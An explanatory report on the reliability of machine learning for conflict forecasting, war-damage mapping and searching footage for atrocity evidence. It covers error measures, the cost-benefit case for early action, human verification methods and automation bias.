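# How reliable machine learning is for conflict early warning and for documenting atrocities

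## What the systems do and how their reliability is measured

Machine learning software finds statistical patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Governments, aid agencies and human rights groups use it to forecast armed conflict, map destruction from satellite images, and search photographs and video for signs of possible crimes. Each use has its own kinds of mistake, such as warning of a war that never comes, marking an intact house as rubble, or missing a clip of a killing. How often these mistakes happen is hard to establish, and the answer depends on how rare the event is, who supplied the correct answers that trained the software, and how the result will be used.

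### A forecast, a map and a search

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University, produces a new forecast of war deaths every month. Its input is a large table in which each row is a country-month, or one country during one month, and the columns hold the country's history of violence and political, economic, demographic and environmental figures. The table that VIEWS gave research teams for a forecasting contest had 123 such columns, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024). According to PRIO's *VIEWS* page, the system predicts the number of deaths for each month up to 36 months ahead and the probability that deaths will cross a given threshold. It makes these forecasts for countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of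 land about 55 km on a side.

PRIO's (2025) central estimates for deaths in 2026 were 28,300 in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan. The tolls already recorded for 2025 when the forecast came out were higher, at 59,600, roughly 14,000 and about 7,200 respectively. PRIO attributed the drop partly to the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 and to the possibility that the wars would end, and added that VIEWS tends to forecast conservatively.

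Other systems forecast slightly different outcomes. The United Nations commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) has its own version of VIEWS, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page describes the output as the probability of at least 25 deaths in a country in a month. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that records political violence worldwide, publishes *CAST monthly results*, which forecast the number of violent events in every country for the next six four-week periods. An accuracy figure for one of these systems is therefore of little use in judging the others.

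Most readers of conflict forecasts are officials. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that governments and bodies such as the UN include forecasts in the dashboards that support their decisions, and that softening the effects of violence is a more realistic use of them than preventing it. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey, reported at an EU workshop in Brussels in March 2025, in which most policymakers used quantitative data regularly but few used AI tools. Respondents cited poor access, lack of training and doubts about the data.

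Software usually makes a damage map by comparing satellite images of a town from before and after the fighting. The images may be ordinary photographs or synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground through cloud and at night. The software gives each building or patch of ground a damage category or score. Relief agencies use the maps to estimate how many people need shelter and what rebuilding will cost, and journalists and investigators use them to work out when a neighbourhood was destroyed.

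Search is a problem because people in a war zone record far more video than any team can watch. Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation, archives such footage from Syria, Ukraine and other wars. If an investigator wants every clip that shows a particular cluster bomb, the software scores each clip for how likely it is to show the weapon and ranks the clips for the investigator to view. Much of this material is user-generated evidence, meaning photographs, video or audio that people recorded on their own devices. If it is publicly available, for instance on social media, it is also open-source evidence, a category that includes satellite images too.

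### Learning from labels

All three kinds of system learn from labelled examples, which are past cases with the right answer attached. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021), the examples are country-months, and the label records whether a conflict broke out in the following month. The paper uses a random forest, which averages the forecasts of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts the country-months into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether more than a certain number of months have passed since the last battle death. A new case goes through the same tests and joins a group of similar past cases. The tree's forecast is the share of that group in which conflict broke out. Image software works differently, usually by adjusting millions of numerical settings until its guesses match the labels, but it depends on the labels just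 as much.

More labelled training data generally makes these systems more accurate, but the gains shrink as the data grows. In *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026), a system called SIREN counted damaged buildings in 1,927 scenes of natural disasters. With 25 labelled training scenes, its count was off by an average of 7.2 buildings per scene. The error fell to 3.2 with 1,600 training scenes and to 2.9 with all 4,627.

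But that error is the distance from the labels, and the labels can be wrong. For conflict forecasts, the labels come from databases that list violent incidents by date, place and number of deaths. The two main ones are ACLED's and that of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor used armed force and at least one person died directly, at a specific place and date. Every month, UCDP's staff read news-agency reports and translations of local media, then check specialised sources to settle unclear cases. They enter low, best and high estimates of deaths. ACLED has broader coverage. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a battle, draws on sources in over 75 languages and publishes weekly. Where reports conflict, it uses the most conservative figure. It enters a zero when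 it has no information on deaths, so a zero can mean either that nobody died or that the number is unknown.

Both databases are incomplete. Högbladh acknowledges that the quality and quantity of media reporting vary vastly between periods and regions. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, cite a comparison with US military records from Afghanistan, which found that only 28.5% of the deadly attacks insurgents started in 2008 reached the international news. They also asked UCDP's coders how far the true toll might lie from the recorded one. Their answers implied under-reporting of around 100% for events with one recorded death, falling to around 30% for events with 100. These expert judgements cover only incidents that somebody reported. Warring parties also distort the record. According to *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, in the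 same week of September 2022 Russia's defence minister put the number of Russian soldiers killed at 5,937 and Ukraine's defence ministry put it at 55,510.

Testing a model against UCDP data therefore measures how well it predicts what UCDP will record. If the model correctly predicts killings in a district that no journalist can reach, the prediction counts as a false alarm. If a government shuts out the press and recorded deaths fall, a model that predicts calm scores well even if the killing continues. A smaller problem is that the monthly data forecasters need for current inputs are provisional. UCDP drops some of those events and adds others before the annual release.

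Damage labels have a similar weakness. Researchers usually have people label damage from overhead images. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of labels for 15,814 buildings after three American hurricanes, one made from satellite images and one from drone images. The two sets disagreed on 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20% relative to the drone labels. Drone images show finer detail, but their labels can also be wrong, since flood damage inside a house may not show from above, and the study had no ground inspections to check them against. None of the 11 public datasets it reviewed had labels from ground inspections either. Hurricanes damage buildings differently from shells, so the 29% does not carry over to war. The lack of ground inspections does, and inspectors have an even harder time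 reaching buildings under fire.

For video, the labels come from clips that human analysts have already checked. These tend to be the ones clear enough to check, with recognisable landmarks, so software that does well on them may do worse on the dark and shaky clips that remain unchecked.

### The measures

Conflict onset is the start of organised violence in a place that was at peace, and each study sets its own threshold for it. Mueller and Rauh use the lowest possible threshold, a single death from organised violence in a country that had none the month before. The base rate is the share of all cases examined in which the event occurs. In their data it was 3.8% for peaceful country-months, but about 0.5% once a country had been at peace for more than two years.

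A system that gives a risk score becomes an alarm when somebody picks a cutoff and treats every score above it as a warning. Three figures then describe its errors:

- Recall is the share of real cases that the system catches. Mueller and Rauh call it the true positive rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of negative cases, such as months that stayed peaceful, that the system wrongly flags.
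- Precision is the share of the system's alarms that are correct.

Lowering the cutoff raises both recall and the false positive rate. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this trade-off across all cutoffs. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mueller and Rauh's model reached 0.92 over all country-months, but 0.79 on what they call the hard problem, forecasting onset in countries with no battle deaths for ten years.

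The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every risk a model reported would make the risks badly wrong without changing the AUC. It would, however, ruin the model's calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives months a 10% risk, violence follows in about 10% of them. Forecasts of a single expected number make calibration hard to check, as Hegre and colleagues point out, and they can also hide the risk of many deaths. A 1% chance of 120 deaths has an expected value of 1.2 deaths, and so does an 80% chance of one death combined with a 20% chance of two. An aid agency would want to prepare for the first case but could probably ignore the second.

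These figures are meaningful only if they come from an out-of-sample test, on cases the model did not see in training. Mueller and Rauh trained their model on data up to January 2005, forecast February, added February's news and violence, retrained, forecast March, and so on to August 2020. Even so, information from the future can leak in. Mueller and Rauh warn that statistical agencies later recode many economic series, so a model tested on today's version of the 2006 figures has inputs that nobody had in 2006. The VIEWS contest avoided this problem by having teams submit forecasts in June 2024 for the year that began in July. For maps and video, the equivalent is a test on a different city or war, and how well a model does there is called transfer.

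A test also needs a baseline for comparison. Hegre and colleagues report that in an earlier contest most of the models, though not all, did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change.

### A worked example

At a base rate of 0.5%, 50 out of 10,000 country-months end in an onset. A recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would both be respectable figures for a model.

| | Onset followed | No onset followed | Total |
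|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 498 | 538 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,452 | 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The model catches 40 of the 50 onsets. It also raises false alarms in 5% of the 9,950 peaceful months, or about 498. About 40 of its 538 alarms are correct, a precision of about 7%.

False alarms far outnumber correct ones because there are 199 peaceful months for every onset, not because the model is faulty. If the base rate were 10%, the same model would catch 800 onsets and raise 450 false alarms, for 64% precision. To reach 50% precision at the original base rate without losing recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.4%, less than a tenth of its current rate.

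Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is a particularly poor measure of how well it predicts rare events. The model in the table is right in 94.9% of months, but a useless model that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.5%. In the data for the VIEWS contest, 87% of country-months and 99% of the monthly figures for the small squares are zeros, so always forecasting peace would also score highly on accuracy.

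VIEWS over-predicted deadly conflict on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, according to *The geometry of conflict* (2026). It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many, so its precision was at most 37%. The paper introduces a competing model, which picked out 8 squares, so the example probably does not show VIEWS at its best.

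### What a warning, a map and a conviction can tolerate

Whether 7% is good enough depends on how people respond to an alarm. If an embassy responds by reading the local press more closely, a dozen false alarms do little harm. Mueller and Rauh consider a more expensive response, using illustrative figures of $100 billion for a war and $1 billion a month for a preventive effort. If the effort works one time in four, the best policy is to act whenever the risk is above about 5%. If it works one time in 20, the cutoff rises to nearly 20%. On those assumptions, the alarms in the table would be worth acting on in the first case and a waste of money in the second.

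If damage-mapping software marks 1,000 intact buildings as destroyed and misses 1,000 destroyed ones, its total for the city is still exactly right, and a planner can use it to estimate how many tents are needed. But the results are wrong for 2,000 individual buildings, so their owners can't rely on them. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people misread drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, and repairable houses were demolished as a result, a case that Manzini and colleagues cite as a warning.

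Low precision is acceptable in a video search because a person views every hit. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 clips show a certain weapon, and the software has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It returns 1,178 clips, of which 180 are correct. The precision is only 15%, but the investigator has nearly 99,000 fewer clips to watch. The serious errors are the 20 clips that the software missed, because nobody will look at them.

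A criminal court judges one accused person's guilt for one set of events, and at the International Criminal Court the judges must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. Software with 95% precision is wrong about one flagged clip in 20 on average, with no indication of which one, so its average record cannot establish what a particular clip shows. A flagged clip goes through two more steps before a verdict. In verification, an investigator establishes what an item shows, where and when it was made and who it came from, for example by matching a minaret and a road junction in a clip to satellite images. The Berkeley Protocol, a UN-backed manual for digital investigations, sets standards for this work. In authentication, the party that offers an item in court has to show that it is what that party says it is, perhaps through the person who filmed it or an archive's records of how the file was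 stored. An item can pass one step and fail the other, as when an investigator is sure where a clip was filmed but has no witness or record that satisfies the judges. Even an undisputed clip may show a crater without showing who fired the shell.

People who work on these systems disagree about what to do with outputs of this quality. Some think governments and agencies should act on them directly, because waiting for certainty leads to more deaths and expense than false alarms do. Others think the outputs should only direct human investigators to places and files worth checking, and that every finding should rest on what the investigators establish. A third group thinks relying on the systems is itself harmful, because their errors and blind spots affect people who are already in danger and have little chance to correct them.

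## The case for acting on what the models report

Supporters of acting directly on model outputs accept that most alarms may be false, because a war usually does far more harm than a wasted effort.

### When a weak warning pays

Mueller and Rauh turned this argument into a rule. Each month, a government ranks countries by forecast risk and intervenes in every country above a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on what an intervention costs, what a war costs, and how often an intervention prevents a war that was otherwise coming. With the illustrative figures already given ($1 billion, $100 billion and a success rate of one in four), the expected costs in billions of dollars are:

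| | Government intervenes | Government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| War was coming | 76 | 100 |
| No war was coming | 1 | 0 |

The 76 is the $1 billion intervention plus a 75% chance of a $100 billion war. The government doesn't know which row it is in, only the risk, r, that war is coming. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 100r, and intervening has an expected cost of 76r + (1 − r), or 1 + 75r. Intervening is cheaper when 25r is greater than 1, which is any risk above 4%. In general, the break-even risk is the cost of an intervention divided by the product of its success rate and the cost of a war.

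When Mueller and Rauh tried different cutoffs on their forecasts for 2005 to 2020, the one with the lowest total cost was 4.7%, close to what the formula gives. About 16% of the alarms at that cutoff were correct. Governments following the rule would have intervened in about 25 countries a month and gained $13 trillion over the period. With a success rate of 5%, they would have intervened in about 10 countries a month and gained $1 trillion.

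Even a much less precise forecast can pass this test. The model in the worked example above raised 538 alarms, of which 40 were correct, a precision of about 7%. Acting on all of them costs $538 billion and prevents a quarter of the 40 wars, or 10, which saves $1,000 billion. Without a forecast, doing nothing would be better than intervening in all 10,000 country-months, which would cost $10,000 billion and save $1,250 billion. So the forecast is worth $462 billion. It would be worth more if the government ignored the lowest-ranked alarms, some of which probably carry risks below 4%.

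These gains depend heavily on the inputs. If interventions prevented fewer than about 13% of wars, acting on the 538 alarms would lose money. The $100 billion is also questionable. Mueller and Rauh compare it with the $226 billion of output that Syria lost between 2011 and 2016, but they count a single death as an onset, and few of the 2,112 onsets in their data led to a war like Syria's. If the average onset cost $20 billion, the break-even risk would be 20%. They report that the model ranks risks about as well when it forecasts only outbreaks with at least 50 deaths, but those are rarer, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

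### The $103 figure

The best-known figure in favour of early action is that $1 spent on prevention saves up to $103. A speaker gave it to officials at the EU workshop that Schvitz and colleagues describe. The anti-poverty campaign ONE rounded the figure and dropped the "up to" in the title of its ONE Data page, *Conflict Prevention is 100 Times Less Costly than Crisis Response*.

The figure comes from *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The analysis relies on simulations that use machine learning forecasts, as the IMF's *How Sound Economic Policy Can Help Prevent Conflict* (2025) notes, so the $103 saved per dollar is an estimate rather than an observed result.

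In the simulation, forecasts based on nearly six million news articles place each country in one of 12 risk stages, from stable peace to intense war. Mueller and colleagues counted how often countries moved between stages from 2000 to 2023. A country at very low risk has a 97% chance of still being there three months later. A country at war has to pass through high-risk stages, where fighting often resumes, before it can return to very low risk. A preventive policy makes moves towards war slightly less likely and those towards peace slightly more likely. The simulation then adds up the losses avoided over an unlimited future, discounted at 4%.

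The $103 rests on these assumptions:

- The policy costs $3 per person per year, plus $40,000 for each death expected at that stage.
- It is 5% effective according to the paper's appendix, although the main text describes an effectiveness of 10%.
- Each death counts as a loss of $900,000 and each refugee as $100. The total also includes emergency aid and lost economic output, which shrinks by 9.2% a year in the most violent stage.

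The most quoted figure, "up to $103", is the average return for countries at high risk with recent violence, one of four groups, under the middle of three scenarios, not the most optimistic. The return is $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and $27 in countries with intense ongoing violence. The $103 therefore mostly reflects the return on stopping wars from restarting, and $75 is the better upper figure for preventing new ones.

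Much of the benefit comes from avoiding lost output. If that benefit is excluded, returns are markedly lower, and under the pessimistic scenario prevention pays for itself in only four of the 12 stages. Earlier, *How Much Is Prevention Worth?* drew partly on Mueller (2017) to estimate a return of $16 per dollar. The new estimate is higher mainly because it counts the later wars that a first war tends to lead to. Mueller and colleagues describe the simulations as an illustration of how benefits build up over time, not as a measure of what any particular policy is worth.

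*If You Only Have a Hammer* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to estimate that the value of using a conflict forecast is more than 60% of GDP. According to the Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict*, the British Foreign Office funded an early version of the forecasting and costing model and has access to it for internal debates.

### How well prevention works

The success rate of prevention is the least certain number in these calculations. Mueller and Rauh concede that good estimates are hard to find, mostly because nobody measures prevention efforts outside countries with a history of conflict. Researchers at the EU workshop asked for a structured database of past interventions for the same reason. Success is also hard to see because a prevented war looks like a false alarm.

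Mueller and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They compared countries whose government budgets unexpectedly improved by at least 1.5% of GDP with countries that had faced a similar forecast of violence. The improvement was followed by 9% fewer conflict deaths. After the IMF approved or reviewed a lending programme, the chance of any battle death in a given month fell by about 1.5 percentage points, and by about 4 points after a year. The IMF result can't separate the Fund's work from that of other donors. Countries whose budgets improve may also differ in ways the forecast doesn't capture, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

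A 9% fall in deaths isn't the same as preventing 9% of wars. But if a policy did prevent 9% of wars, the break-even risk would be about 11% using Mueller and Rauh's cost figures, so acting on the 7% forecast would lose money.

Mueller and colleagues still find large returns at 5% or 10% effectiveness because they assume much cheaper interventions. In one of their examples, early prevention in a country the size of Pakistan costs $164 million a quarter, compared with $3 billion in the older framework. Cost also affects whether governments could afford the policy. Twenty-five interventions a month at $1 billion each would cost $300 billion a year, while official aid to fragile and conflict-affected countries was about $130 billion in 2022. Budgets have tightened since then, and *Warning Without Response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, puts the 2025 humanitarian funding shortfall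 at $32 billion.

The dispute is largely about whether spending $3 per person can meaningfully reduce risk. The budget improvement linked to 9% fewer deaths would cost donors about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya. Mueller and colleagues reply that the simulated benefits in peaceful but high-risk countries would justify spending more than $200 per person a year.

### What a false alarm costs

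In the table of costs, intervening in a country where no war was coming wastes $1 billion and does no other damage. That probably understates the harm. Mueller and colleagues found that unexpected public spending cuts of at least 1.1% of GDP were followed by 8.5% more conflict deaths, so a badly designed economic programme could endanger a country that was at peace.

A public warning could itself do harm. Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that fear of violence lowers asset prices and discourages investment, and a false alarm could have the same effect. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that a published forecast might help cause the violence it predicts, or prompt a response that makes it wrong. Governments may also resent appearing on a list of likely wars. None of the estimates includes the cost of these harms, but even a modest cost would matter. If each false alarm in the worked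 example did another $1 billion of damage, the 538 alarms would cost $1,036 billion in all, slightly more than they save.

Too many false alarms may also lead officials to ignore the correct ones. Schvitz and colleagues report that policymakers already resist algorithmic decisions and that some prefer intelligence gathered by people.

Supporters of early action argue that the scoring makes some alarms look worse than they were. Mueller and Rauh's model put Lesotho above the cutoff during its political crisis in 2014. Gunfire broke out that August in what observers called a coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no onset, so the alarm counts as false. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk stayed above the cutoff for a long time before violence began. Most of those monthly alarms were scored as false, but a prevention effort with lasting effects might have helped.

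Governments can also keep sensitive forecasts confidential, as participants at the EU workshop suggested, and choose measures that are useful even if no war is coming, such as job programmes. But Mueller and colleagues note that policies that are good for growth don't always make a country more stable.

The most practical way to deal with false alarms is to match the response to the warning. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) argues that organisations should decide what early action they could take before they choose a model. It points to the EU's system, which pairs forecasts of risk over the next one to four years with slow measures such as education and youth employment. A false alarm then leads to an extra school programme, which costs far less than an unnecessary peacekeeping mission.

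### Ranges instead of single numbers

A single expected death toll can hide a small risk of a large war, so it isn't enough information for choosing a response in proportion to the danger. Hegre and colleagues argue that single forecasts are least informative in peaceful countries where tension is rising. The most likely outcome there for the next month is usually still no violence, so the best single forecast tends to stay around zero, even though these are the countries where a warning would be most useful.

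In the VIEWS contest, teams could submit a probability distribution as 15 to 1,000 simulated death tolls for a given place and month. If 30 of 1,000 simulated tolls are above 500, the forecast risk of more than 500 deaths there that month is 3%. An embassy planning an evacuation and an agency stocking food can each apply their own threshold to the same forecast.

Distributions would also improve the cost calculation. Instead of assigning a cost of $100 billion to every onset, a planner could attach a cost to each simulated toll and take the average, so that a skirmish no longer counts the same as the war in Syria. However, the small chances of very large tolls would then dominate the answer, and they are the hardest part of a forecast to check. An event with a 3% risk should happen about once in 33 forecasts, so telling 3% from 1% takes a great many forecasts. Officials also have to be able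 to read the result, and many of them lack training in data.

### Fast and free maps

The case for acting on damage maps is mostly about avoiding delay. Analysts can map damage reliably by comparing detailed commercial satellite images, but *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too slow and expensive for a long war across a large country. Image companies often release their images free after natural disasters but typically not during wars. The paper's tool uses free radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites to estimate the probability of damage for each 10-metre square in each three-month period. Its estimates for all of Ukraine indicate that over 400,000 buildings, about 2.7% of the total, were probably damaged in two years. Anyone can run it on another area through a web page.

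Users set the tool's cutoff with a slider, so they can weigh false alarms against missed damage much as Mueller and Rauh's policymaker does. At the team's stricter setting, 90% of detections are correct, but the tool finds fewer than half of the damaged sites. Dietrich and colleagues suggest a high cutoff for regional totals and a lower one for finding individual buildings that others have overlooked.

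Speed mattered even more in Gaza. *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War* (Scher and Van Den Hoek, 2025) compared radar images taken before and during the war. Radar echoes from an intact building stay similar from one satellite pass to the next, and damage disrupts them. The method can map damage within hours of receiving an image, and the study tracked damage roughly weekly for a year. The UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, whose analysts mark damage by eye, took about a month to publish each survey.

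In the first six weeks, the radar method found about 2,300 newly damaged buildings a day. At that rate, a flawless month-old map would have shown fewer than a third of the buildings damaged by the end of the sixth week. The radar method missed about a quarter of the locations that UNOSAT marked over the year, so in a fast-moving war the radar map was probably more complete. Journalists and aid organisations used early results while commercial companies were restricting images and few outsiders could enter Gaza.

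The radar method's other advantage is that anyone can download the images and repeat the analysis. UNOSAT doesn't publish the building outlines it uses, so outsiders can't fully explain why it counted 163,778 damaged locations in September 2024 while the radar method counted 175,691.

Scher and Van Den Hoek also propose using the maps to monitor ceasefires. The rate of new damage fell by 78% during the truce of November 2023. A false detection is more serious when monitoring a ceasefire, because it could support a mistaken accusation that one side had broken the truce. For individual buildings, Scher and Van Den Hoek recommend using the radar maps to decide where to order detailed images. Dietrich and colleagues write that their tool should complement human analysts, not replace them.

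## The case for using models only to direct human investigators

Scher and Van Den Hoek advise using the radar map to decide where to order detailed images of individual buildings, and this also works as a general rule. A model's output can be a good reason to look at a country, a street or a video, but it cannot settle what happened there. This applies even to good models, because someone still has to find out which of their alarms are correct, as 40 of the 538 were in the worked example.

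### Forecasts as a starting point

The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* describes an annual ranking of more than 160 countries by their risk of a new mass killing. The project, hosted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, treats the top 30 as high-risk but regards the ranking as a starting point for analysis rather than its result.

Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024), in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, likewise want forecasts mainly to help analysts think and to alert them to wars they did not expect, partly because automated data contain mistakes that a person would catch at once. One automated database, for example, recorded a conflict between Zimbabwe and the United States based on an article about a hippopotamus attack at Victoria Falls. They also want models whose workings people can inspect, even if those models are slightly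 less accurate. An analyst who is given only a 12% risk has nothing to check, but if she also knows that the risk rose because of fighting in a neighboring country, she can find out whether that fighting is likely to spread.

The European Union already divides the work this way, as *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024) explains. Once a year, a statistical model ranks countries by their risk of violence, using public data such as inequality, infant mortality and past conflict. Its developers tuned it to give false alarms rather than underestimate risks, which makes sense only if people screen the results. The model cannot take account of very recent events, such as a new military alliance, so diplomats and intelligence staff add their own assessments. Senior officials then choose 10 priorities from a list of 20 countries, weighing the EU's interests and influence in each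 country as well as the danger. They would still have to make this choice if the model were better, because it is a political one.

Nobody tests the human part of this process as carefully as the model. Bressan notes that analysts rarely have to state their judgements in standard terms, so a persuasive colleague may sway them more than strong evidence does. She recommends that they express their judgements as percentages. Until they do, it is hard to know whether their changes to the ranking improve it.

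### From a search to a finding

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (advance version 2020, final version 2022) gives the fullest account of human investigators' work with photographs and video. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It sets out six phases, which investigators may repeat many times in one case.

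1. **Search.** Investigators write down a question and a list of keywords in every relevant language. They log the terms and search engines that led to each useful item, because different engines return different results. They may use software to repeat searches, but they record its name, its version and what they entered.
2. **Preliminary assessment.** Before copying an item, they judge whether it is relevant, whether it looks reliable and whether the platform is likely to delete it. Graphic footage can be the best proof of a crime and is also among the likeliest material to disappear, so they often copy it first and verify it later.
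3. **Collection.** They save at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. Ideally they also save the media file, its metadata (information about how and when a device made the file), the surrounding comments and the collector's name. They then compute a hash, a string of characters that a formula derives from the file's contents. If even one pixel changes, the string changes too.
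4. **Preservation.** They leave the original untouched and work on copies. A chain of custody records everyone who held the file, when, and what they did with it. From time to time they recompute the hashes of a random sample of files to make sure that nothing has decayed.
5. **Verification.** They examine the source, the digital file and the content, and check whether the three are consistent.
6. **Analysis.** They combine verified items to map incidents, trace links between people or establish a pattern of attacks. Gaps in the analysis send them back to searching.

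The hash and the chain of custody show only that a file in court is the one the investigator downloaded, so the case depends mostly on verifying that the video was genuine when it was downloaded.

### One clip from Aleppo

Cozzens (2014) describes how Amnesty International's crisis team checked the location of a video from Aleppo, Syria. The team found it on a YouTube channel called "msaken hanano", the name of a district in the city. The name was a clue but not proof, since anyone can name a channel after a place. Because the moving camera showed only part of the scene at a time, the team joined stills from the video into a panorama and used Google Maps to corroborate the location.

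Location is one of five checks in Amnesty International's *An open source methodology for mapping tear gas misuse* (2020). For a clip like the one from Aleppo, the other four would work roughly as follows.

A researcher checks the origin of a video by running stills from it through a reverse image search. If the same pictures were online before the alleged attack, somebody has attached old footage to a new event. She checks the source by looking at whether other posts from the account that posted it fit the account's stated location, and whether the same person appears on other platforms.

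The date is harder to establish. Nearly all social media platforms strip out the metadata, and the upload time gives only the latest possible date. Shadows can narrow the range. In late December the midday sun over Aleppo is only about 30 degrees above the horizon, so a 10-metre lamp post casts a shadow at least 17 metres long. If its shadow in the clip is 10 metres long, the clip was not filmed then. The sun follows almost the same path on two dates each year, so the researcher also needs weather records, or satellite images that show when a nearby building collapsed.

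She corroborates the clip by comparing it with other footage and with testimony from witnesses her colleagues have interviewed. Amnesty International (2022) also has arms experts study craters and fragments. According to Amnesty International's *Inside Amnesty's Crisis Evidence Lab*, its staff identified American-supplied white phosphorus shells in photographs of Israeli munitions taken at Sderot in October 2023.

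Even verified footage may leave the main question open. When the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) calls footage "verified", it means investigators have confirmed the place and date with high confidence, but they can only occasionally identify the perpetrators or victims.

### Why a person has to answer for the finding

One reason to have human investigators draw the conclusions is that they can be questioned. OHCHR warns that heads of investigations often have to testify and must be able to explain their teams' methods, tools and decisions. A defence lawyer can ask an investigator why they ruled out a similar-looking street two blocks away. If software identified the location and gave only a score of 0.93, the lawyer could ask only about the software in general.

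People can also give reasons that others can check. An investigator who matches a minaret, a road junction and a water tower to a satellite image can mark all three, and a sceptic can check the matches without trusting the investigator. This is probably the strongest argument, but it doesn't fully exclude machines. OHCHR accepts automated processes if their users understand them and if either the users or the developers can explain them in court. If software marked the same three landmarks, its answer would be just as easy to check.

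The third consideration is context, because people who incite violence online often use coded words that outsiders and software both miss. Local knowledge matters for data too. Murphy and colleagues describe how analysts with the UN mission in Congo put many separate Mayi-Mayi militias under one label, which later led to wrongful accusations against communities. Since human analysts made this mistake, the case supports using investigators who know the place, rather than just any human investigators.

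### More footage than people can check

Amnesty's tear gas project covered 500 videos in 18 months, or about 28 a month. It drew on every partner in the Digital Verification Corps, a network of trained volunteers that had groups at seven universities, according to *Digital Verification and its Discontents*. At that pace, the 1,178 clips that the software flagged in the earlier search example would take three and a half years to verify, and all 100,000 would take 300 years. The team also did other research and built a website in those 18 months, so verification alone must be faster. Even at ten times that pace, the full archive would take 30 years.

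Hiring more people would help. *Closing cases with open-source* (White, 2023) proposes a permanent body to help international criminal investigators use footage of this kind. But there are limits to how much anyone should watch. OHCHR warns that graphic material can cause secondary trauma and advises investigators to work in pairs, take breaks and turn off the sound when they don't need it.

Investigators need software to search large archives, which weakens the claim that it only directs them. They can overrule the software on the clips it flags, but they don't review the other 98,822. Even if an investigator watched 1,000 of those at random, she would probably find none of the 20 relevant clips that the software missed, and that result would also be compatible with nearly 300 misses. She could not tell whether the software had found 90% of the relevant clips or less than 40%.

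### When reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion, or to overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. Human review adds nothing if reviewers approve whatever the software flags.

Even a little deference to the software would add many false clips to the video search's verified collection. Of the 1,178 flagged clips, 180 are correct and 998 are not. If reviewers confirm 95% of the correct clips and mistakenly confirm 2% of the others, they end up with 171 correct clips and about 20 false ones. If deference raises the 2% to 20%, the number of false clips rises to about 200, and more than half of the verified collection is wrong.

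In medical experiments, AI errors have made radiologists much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study of cancers the AI missed, in which radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity (recall) than those who used it.

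The effect looks smaller when people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. That 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right.

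Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a similar order in a military task. They asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to classify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The public changed theirs in 11.6% of cases and the cadets in 6.5%. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped. But the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time. The public were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

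Training may not easily prevent over-reliance, either. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, while those who knew least were slightly averse to it.

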